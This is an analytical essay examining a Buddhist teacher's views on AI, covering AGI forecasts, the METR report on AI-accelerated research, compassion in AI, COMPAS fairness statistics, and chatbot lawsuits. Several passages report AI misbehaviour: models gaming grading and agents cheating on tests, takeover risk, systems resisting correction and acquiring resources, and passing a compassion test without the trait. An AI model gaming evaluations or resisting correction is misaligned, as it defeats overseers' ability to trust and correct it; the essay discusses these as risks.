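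A recent warning from Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI from human feedback, also doesn't depend on machine consciousness, so doubts about machine consciousness don't answer it. Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026) that he told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to the article, the worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. The agents that cheated in Gray Swan's tests were already doing this on a small scale. Cheating on a test is still far from taking over, and Christiano's forecast is one expert's judgement.

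Someone can share Mirghafori's view of machine minds and fear AI more because of it. A Tricycle essay on ChatGPT argues that AIs don't feel and so fall outside the class of sentient beings that Buddhist ethics protects. It adds that they also can't make ethical choices, which it calls "terrifying" given the power they might have.

If Searle is right, every computer program is weak AI however capable it becomes, including one that seizes control of a power grid. Mirghafori's advice to worry about weak AI would then cover a takeover too. She leaves takeovers out in her 2019 essay because she also claims that with weak AI "the humans are still behind the wheel". This doesn't follow from her definition, which concerns whether a system has a mind, not whether people can stop it.

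By May 2024 she had partly separated the two. On Return on Intelligence she described artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the hypothesis that machines could one day define their own tasks and learn them without human help. She called the idea that they might also be conscious and have feelings a second hypothesis on top of the first, and set it aside as unnecessary to the discussion. This clearly improves on the 2019 essay. She still told listeners not to fear machine overlords, but her reason was now mostly that AGI did not exist and might never.

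### How the forecasts have fared

Her reassurance therefore depends on a forecast. In 2019 she wrote that even the most optimistic proponents put strong AI decades away. This was too sweeping, since the inventor Ray Kurzweil had been predicting human-level machine intelligence by 2029 since at least 2005. In May 2024 she said that many scientists thought AGI impossible, and that even people who believed it was around the corner put it "ten, 20 years away at least". That was also inaccurate, as Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had said in October 2023 that he saw a 50% chance of AGI by 2028.

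If the ten years she gave in May 2024 was her own estimate, it runs until 2034, so nobody can yet call it wrong. Her example of AGI was a computer-vision system that decides to take up speech recognition, then finds the data, cleans it and trains itself. Much of that is ordinary AI research, and AI now does a good deal of it.

The best evidence comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic gave it access to internal data for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR published on 5 November 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence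 METR found most informative, saying the evidence could accelerate other developers' progress.

In January 2024, by contrast, Mirghafori's position was that AI's capacity to improve itself "does not exist now—and may never exist", according to the Deep Transformation notes. The notes attribute recent progress to larger models, more computing power and storage, and faster training. If she meant a program that rewrites itself without human involvement, METR's finding doesn't refute her, since it concerns a company whose researchers get help from AI. But that distinction offers little reassurance about how much time there is to prepare, because a feedback loop that includes people can still speed up, and "may never exist" now looks like a poor guide to planning.

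METR's finding also doesn't address part of her definition. It concerns tasks that somebody has specified, and she reserved the term AGI for systems that can set tasks for themselves. By that standard, a system could do every job a person might give it, better than any human, and still count as narrow. The definition is coherent, but it classes much of what people fear about AGI as narrow AI, which she described as already here.

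She qualified her forecasts in 2024. She said that people should be concerned about AGI in the long term and "keep an eye out", and she allowed that ChatGPT might acquire the creativity and nuance she had found it lacked. She does not appear to have revised the forecasts since. The announcement of her October 2025 Tricycle event includes a question about what agency means when people consider AI, given the Buddhist view of interdependence, but no predictions. Any change of mind is most likely to appear in the September 2026 talk "Wise Practice in the Age of AI".

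Mirghafori can fairly reply that none of this progress shows that a machine is conscious. A system could do all of Anthropic's research without having any inner life. She can also say that present harms such as biased software and deepfakes need attention whichever forecast is right, a view she shares with Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist she cited in 2024.

Both replies are correct, but the second doesn't require anyone to stop worrying about the future. In 2019 Mirghafori wrote that giving up fears of strong AI would free people's energies for weak AI, which assumes that the two concerns compete. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a version of this assumption in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), using survey experiments with 10,800 people. Reading about catastrophic risks made participants more worried about catastrophe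 and no less worried about immediate harms. The public doesn't seem to have a fixed supply of concern, though the two issues could still compete for research funding and legislators' time, which the surveys didn't measure.

### Fear as something to use

In her 2019 essay, Mirghafori argued that understanding should dissolve the fear of overlords, but she also said that many Buddhist teachings regard fear as "a valuable ally". Her examples were *hiri* and *ottappa*, which she glossed as fear of moral remorse and of disesteem. She also cited the scholar Giuliano Giustarini, who calls stirring up fear and letting go of it "two essential steps of the same process". She concluded that Buddhists should not freeze, but should use their "voice, votes, and energy" to get AI systems designed with kindness, fairness and honesty.

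The two Pali terms are more specific than the English word "fear". *Hiri* is a sense of shame that comes from self-respect, and *ottappa* is dread of the consequences of doing wrong, including other people's blame. In the Anguttara Nikaya the Buddha calls them guardians of the world, without which people would mate as indiscriminately as goats and sheep. The commentaries compare wrongdoing to an iron rod with dung on one end and the other end red-hot. *Hiri* keeps a person from touching the dung, and *ottappa* from touching the hot end.

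Both are therefore fears about one's own conduct. They apply much better to an engineer about to release a carelessly built system than to a filmgoer afraid of robots, and to that extent they support Mirghafori's shift of attention from the machines to the people. But they are no reason to put present dangers ahead of future ones. A researcher who is training a model despite suspecting that it could escape control has as good a reason for *ottappa* as one who is building a biased hiring tool.

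Mirghafori's advice to let go of the other fear depends on that fear being unfounded, which is a factual question that Buddhist psychology can't settle. In January 2024 she objected to "fear mongering" about AGI and recommended equanimity. Equanimity is a way of facing a danger of any size, so someone could accept Christiano's estimate and stay calm. Her teaching on death is similar, since her deathbed test for decisions told people to imagine dying in a week or a month rather than decades from now. Death is certain and AGI is not, but she could just as well have asked her listeners to imagine that AGI was close.

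### Benevolent or compassionate AI

In the January 2024 recording, starting at 54:23, Mirghafori explains why she prefers the term "benevolent AI" to "compassionate AI." Her reason is not in the show notes.

M. J. Crockett, a psychologist at Princeton, has since given a reason to be wary of the second phrase. In *What AI Can't Know*, published by Lion's Roar on 2 December 2026, Crockett argues that compassion cannot be programmed, because ethical wisdom is embodied and relational, and people cultivate it "warm hand to warm hand". Crockett describes lying under aspen trees with the Zen teacher Joan Halifax a few days before Halifax had heart surgery, and remarks that nobody can lie in the grass with a chatbot.

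Crockett mainly criticizes the hope that powerful AI can be made safe by teaching it Buddhist ethics. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the Dalai Lama for advice in 2025, and Anthropic has consulted Buddhist scholars. Crockett acknowledges the appeal of a teacher that can quote any sutra at any hour and has no bodily temptations, but asks whether "Buddhist AI" might be a contradiction or even a delusion. At an event described in *Compassion at the Frontier*, Crockett also objected to the claim that chatbots can replace therapists, arguing that it degrades human empathy by treating compassion as "hard work we'd rather avoid".

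Neither Crockett nor Mirghafori expects a program to have the inner side of compassion, but they seem to differ about what to hope for from AI. According to the Deep Transformation notes, one of the uses that most excited Mirghafori was an AI mentor that helps people be their best selves. Crockett would presumably see that as handing over to a machine the part of ethical life that most needs another person.

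Crockett's argument is persuasive about teachers, because a student learns something from a teacher who is ill and might die that a chatbot can't offer. It is less persuasive as an objection to building care into AI. According to the Buddhist website Wise Attention, scientists and Buddhist thinkers have proposed setting aside whether AI is sentient and making care and compassion the overarching goals of every system. A program could in principle act as a compassionate person would want it to without feeling compassion, just as a well-designed pill dispenser protects a patient without being aware of them.

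The harder problem with the proposal, which Omohundro described in 2008, is that a system told to reduce suffering would still have reasons to resist correction and acquire resources. A system that scored well on a test of compassion might also have learned only how to pass it.

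## What non-harm asks of people who build and use AI

In her 2019 Lion's Roar essay, Mirghafori wrote that people design the learning algorithm and choose the data, so a bias in either will show up in the system's decisions. She therefore wanted developers to watch over the fairness of their data, people's privacy and how their systems are used.

### What builders owe

She gave several examples in May 2024 on Return on Intelligence. An image-recognition system, possibly Google's, had learned from too narrow a range of skin tones and failed to detect darker faces. Programs that screened résumés had picked up recruiters' prejudices against women and people with "ethnic" names. She asked whether the training data was inclusive.

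Inclusive data is a better remedy for the first problem than for the second. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classify a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Companies can greatly reduce such errors by adding pictures of darker-skinned women to the training data. But a hiring program may have been trained on plenty of women's résumés and still reject them because the company used to. More of the same data would only make the program reproduce the company's past decisions more accurately.

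Her 2019 example of mortgage algorithms that perpetuate racial bias also raises the question of what to compare them with. That year, Robert Bartlett and colleagues at Berkeley reported that algorithmic lenders charged Black and Latino borrowers more than comparable white borrowers, but that the gap was about 40% smaller than with face-to-face lenders. A builder who withdrew a biased program might therefore leave Black and Latino borrowers worse off if they turned to face-to-face lenders instead.

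Fairness can also conflict with privacy. A face-recognition system that works equally well on everyone needs pictures of many kinds of people, and the police can then use it to identify people it used to miss. Mirghafori asked companies to account for how they store, share and protect data, and to be able to explain an algorithm's decisions instead of calling it a black box. She didn't say what to do when these duties conflict.

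She recommended the "AI Bill of Rights" to listeners as a guide to such concerns. The White House science office published it in October 2022 under the full name Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Its principles were safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and a human alternative to automated decisions. It was never law, and it disappeared from the White House website when the administration changed in January 2025. It is still available in the archive of the Biden White House.

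On weapons, Mirghafori warned in 2019 against giving machines "power over life and death without human oversight". Oversight at least keeps someone in place who can refuse, but the first precept requires more, since a soldier who approves every strike is still killing people. The Pali texts also tell lay followers not to trade in weapons, so an engineer who took them literally would have to leave a weapons project whether a human or a machine gave the final order.

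### COMPAS and two kinds of fairness

In 2019, Mirghafori's main example of racial bias was COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. She wrote that it predicts a higher risk for Black defendants than they pose, which is very close to the wording of ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. That investigation examined scores from Broward County, Florida, where officials used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The reporters counted a score of 5 or more as "higher risk" and checked who was arrested for a new offence within two years.

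| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, rearrested | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, not rearrested | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, rearrested | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, not rearrested | 990 | 1,139 |

COMPAS had labelled 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants who were not rearrested as higher risk, a false positive rate of 45%. For white defendants the rate was 23% (349 of 1,488). COMPAS made the opposite mistake more often for white defendants, labelling 48% of those who were rearrested as low risk, compared with 28% of the Black defendants who were rearrested.

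Northpointe, the developer, instead looked at how often defendants with the same label were rearrested. Among those labelled higher risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were rearrested, so the label meant about the same chance of rearrest for both groups. Northpointe's products now carry the equivant name, and equivant's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias. *Fairness in machine learning* quotes the makers as saying that a given score "translates into roughly the same chance of recidivism, regardless of race". ProPublica agreed that the label was about equally accurate for both groups, but replied that the errors still fell more heavily on Black defendants.

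Both sides had their sums right. Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) that no tool could generally have satisfied both. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends (its base rate), PPV the share of those labelled high risk who reoffend, FNR the share of reoffenders the tool misses, and FPR the false positive rate. Then:

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \cdot (1-FNR)$$

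The formula comes from counting people. The tool correctly flags a fraction 1 − FNR of the reoffenders. For each reoffender it flags, it wrongly flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people who didn't reoffend. The false positive rate is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by the total number who didn't reoffend.

In ProPublica's data the base rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so the first term is 1.06 and 0.65 respectively. If a designer made the label equally reliable for both groups (a PPV of 60%) and missed the same share of reoffenders in both (40%), the false positive rate would still be 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants.

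The designer could equalise the errors instead. If both groups had COMPAS's overall error rates of 32% false positives and 37% misses, 67% of the Black defendants labelled higher risk would reoffend, but only 56% of the white ones. The county would be detaining white defendants on weaker evidence. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) notes that this conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or the tool makes no false positives. It adds that Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan independently proved a similar impossibility theorem.

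*The impossibility of "fairness"* (2017) offers some support for Mirghafori's claim about COMPAS. In ProPublica's counts, COMPAS labelled 59% of Black defendants higher risk and 51% were rearrested, compared with 35% and 39% of white defendants. But ProPublica's "higher risk" included medium scores, and a medium score isn't a prediction that someone will reoffend. Mirghafori reported one measure fairly but presented it as a complete account.

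*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that a processing error in ProPublica's data had inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, though this made little difference to the false positive rates. A more basic problem is that ProPublica, like the developer, could only count arrests. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing, and a larger or more inclusive set of arrest records wouldn't remove it.

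A commitment to non-harm means that a developer should measure the errors for each group and publish them, and that a county shouldn't jail people on the strength of a label that is wrong about four times in ten without looking for something better. It doesn't settle which errors to equalise, because a false positive can keep a harmless person in jail and a false negative can leave a future victim unprotected. Goodwill towards both people doesn't determine how to weigh one harm against the other.

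*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using equal false positive rates as the measure of fairness. One reason to agree is that a police force could lower the false positive rate for Black people by arresting many more harmless Black people, who would get low scores and be counted as correct predictions. The rate also doesn't reflect what a county does with a high score. If a high score led to a ride to court and help finding work instead of jail, a false positive would do very little damage. Non-harm is probably more useful for asking what a county does with the scores than for choosing between the statistics.

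### Karma as habit

Mirghafori bases her advice to users on a different side of karma from the one she used to assign responsibility. In the 2017 dialogue that Tricycle published, she responded to Omohundro's story about Alexa and rude children by calling habits "karmic tendencies". Someone who gets angry once is more likely to get angry again, and repetition strengthens the tendency. Children who practise rudeness on Alexa could therefore keep the habit for life.

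In this argument, rudeness to Alexa harms the child's character and the people the child lives with, so Mirghafori can recommend politeness to machines while denying that they have minds. Kant similarly argued that people who are cruel to animals become hard towards other people.

The evidence falls well short of showing that the habit spreads "through life". In 2021 Alexis Hiniker and colleagues at the University of Washington reported an experiment in which a voice agent taught 22 children to say a nonsense word to make it talk faster. Most tried the word on a parent, often as a joke, but few used it on a researcher they had just met. Children seem to know the difference between a gadget and a stranger. Builders can also help. In 2018 Amazon added a setting that has Alexa thank children who say "please".

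In 2025 Mirghafori extended the argument to ChatGPT, asking whether people prompt it kindly and whether they rely on it to think for them or with them. Randima Fernando, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology who has served on Spirit Rock's board, has nearly the opposite worry about children. He told Lion's Roar that a friendly chatbot with good privacy and no harmful stereotypes could still lead a child astray, because real people are harder to talk to and children need practice talking to them. By that argument, even a child who is always polite to a chatbot may not be learning how to talk to people.

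The show notes to Mirghafori's January 2024 interview on Deep Transformation list "personal choice engineering" at 32:11, shortly before a segment on resisting temptation, but don't define it. It may be a version of "choice architecture", the behavioural economists' term for arranging options so that people choose well, applied to one's own life. Omohundro described a similar idea in 2017, in which a person instructs a private AI in advance to step in when they are about to buy a car on impulse.

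Mirghafori's 2025 essay gives plenty of advice that would count as non-harm. She suggests taking three breaths before unlocking a phone, setting a timer for draining apps, and checking for a clenched jaw before sending an email. She also retells a story about four people asked to kill a chicken. The first kills it. The second refuses because somebody is watching, the third because the chicken can see them, and the fourth because they can see themselves. She wants people to behave like the fourth when they are anonymous online.

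This is sensible advice for an irritable email, but it is less convincing for products that companies design to be hard to put down. Fernando said that even very experienced meditators struggle with these, and recommended renunciation, by which he meant keeping devices further away, turning off notifications and limiting use. Mirghafori wrote that people can reclaim their time "not by renouncing technology, but by using it deliberately". Both recommend limits, but Fernando is probably right to rely less on willpower in the moment.

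Griefbots, programs that imitate a dead person, are a harder case for users. Mirghafori discussed them in a series dated May and June 2025 in AI and Faith's *Artificial Intelligence and Grief Resources*. According to the episode summary, she asks how technology can "deepen or distort our mourning" in the light of impermanence, but the summary gives no verdict. The little research there is points against seeing a griefbot as a refusal to let go, though her teaching on death could easily be read that way. In Scientific American's *How AI Is Transforming the Grieving Process*, the host and her guest discussed findings that bereaved users became more sociable, which the guest put down to other people's discomfort with grief. People choose griefbots for themselves, so these findings don't show that one would help everybody. Her question from the 2025 essay, whether an activity supports well-being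 and connection or pulls a person into confusion, seems a better guide than a general rule.

### Right speech and the ChatGPT lawsuits

None of Mirghafori's published statements applies the five precepts to AI one by one, and her written teachings on the path factors don't mention AI. In *The Eightfold Path* (2023), she turned the Buddha's tests of good speech into questions to ask before speaking, added one about whether the words create harmony, and applied them to texts, emails and social media. In *How Right Action and Loving-Kindness Work Together*, she wrote that right action means putting care for all beings into practice as well as refraining from harm. Her talk *Wise Livelihood* (2019) has no published transcript. The applications to AI in the rest of this discussion of speech and the lawsuits are therefore inferences, not her teaching.

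The second precept, against taking what is not given, applies well to voice cloning. A scammer who clones a grandson's voice to ask for money breaks it, and also breaks the fourth precept, against lying. Mirghafori said in 2024 that the amount of recorded speech needed to imitate someone had become "scary short". Fernandez had just mentioned Imran Khan, the imprisoned former prime minister of Pakistan, whose cloned voice had addressed the public. Khan's own party made that recording from notes he had sent through his lawyers, and labelled it as AI. The party broke neither precept, because Khan gave his voice and nobody lied about the recording.

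A chatbot that flatters also fails the standard of right speech, because its answers can be gentle and agreeable without being true or beneficial. State authorities now allege this, among other things, about ChatGPT. Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026) that eight US state attorneys general sued the company on 14 October, after Florida did in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. More than a dozen private suits also allege harm. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. No court has yet decided whether the states' allegations are true.

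If they are, the precept against killing would still not settle the matter, since presumably nobody at OpenAI wanted a user to die. But non-harm covers more than intentional killing. The Buddha told Rahula to stop an action on finding that it does harm, and a company that learned its product was encouraging suicidal users and carried on would fail that test. The allegation that ChatGPT failed to discourage suicide concerns an omission, which a rule of restraint doesn't cover. Mirghafori's account of right action does cover it, because it requires active care, and she also wrote that silence "isn't always wise speech".

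It is much less clear what active care would require. Suppose OpenAI runs a program that flags users at risk of suicide and alerts a parent or a crisis service. It will miss some people in danger and expose others who were only writing a novel or asking about a friend. Lowering the threshold for an alert would mean fewer missed cases but more false alarms, much as with COMPAS, though here most people would accept many false alarms to prevent one death. Cutting off every conversation about suicide would also do harm. Fernando pointed out that hundreds of millions of people with mental health problems have no therapist, and he thought carefully trained chatbots might answer simpler questions and refer the harder ones to humans.

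OpenAI's reply is relevant to the claims about children, but age-specific protections would do little for an adult with delusions. Mirghafori's advice to users, to pause and ask "Is this beneficial?", wouldn't help much either, because a person in a crisis may not be steady enough to follow it. Most of the duty therefore has to fall on the company.

### Incentives, laws and votes

A company may have a reason to neglect that duty if caution drives users away. On Return on Intelligence, Mirghafori told listeners to ask what they were optimising for and who was being left out. Fernandez then raised the general problem that investors reward growth "almost by any means necessary". She answered that if the conflict were really insoluble, people could only sit and do nothing. But she said plenty of entrepreneurs do good work within the system while resisting it a little, and those who chase ever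 more money end up burnt out. She added that leaders shape companies in their own image, so a change of culture starts with the person.

This answer is too easy. The fact that some companies are ethical doesn't show that a company can stay ethical when a rival gains by cutting corners. Burnout gives a founder a reason to change course, but it doesn't protect people from being harmed by a founder who is successful and content.

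Fernando said the trouble is "misaligned incentives more than bad people". People rotate through positions in the system like placeholders, he said, though whoever holds a position is still responsible in some ways. He gave the example of YouTube and Instagram, which brought out their own very short videos after TikTok's took off, regardless of what anyone there thought about attention spans. He wants laws that put the cost of harm back on companies' balance sheets through real liability, and that penalize companies for moving ahead irresponsibly even when nobody could have named the harm beforehand. He also said that Buddhists, especially in the Theravada world he knows best, can be too individual in their approach.

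He still thinks Buddhism has a lot to offer. He argued that designers need to define thriving before they can build for it, and that the Buddhist account of dissatisfaction and its causes supplies a definition. The teaching that everything arises from conditions also directs attention to the economic system around a product as well as its maker. Sarkissian, who interviewed Peter Hershock, ends with an idea closer to Mirghafori's, that people have to recognise themselves in harmful systems of competition and convenience before they can reform them.

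Fernando's criticism applies much more to Mirghafori's 2024 interview than to her 2019 essay. In the essay she welcomed guidelines and regulations, pointed to more than a dozen working groups on ethical design at the engineers' organisation IEEE, and told Buddhists to use their votes. So she doesn't believe that personal ethics is enough, though she has never explained how it and regulation fit together. Each may make up for what the other lacks. Liability changes what is profitable, but regulators usually learn about hidden defects from someone inside the company who is willing to speak.

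Omohundro complained in the 2017 dialogue that Americans choose between two options every two years, which tells a government very little about what they care about. Voters also don't get to decide details such as an acceptable false positive rate. Local rules give people more of a chance to influence how AI is used. In 2019, Mirghafori gave the example of San Francisco, which had just banned the police and other city agencies from using face recognition.

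Despite that ban, San Francisco officers had asked other police forces to run face searches for them, the Washington Post reported in May 2024. Mirghafori had asked people to use their votes, but in March 2024 the city's voters used theirs to loosen the limits on police surveillance. They approved Proposition E, which allowed the police to try out new surveillance technology for up to a year before getting a policy approved.
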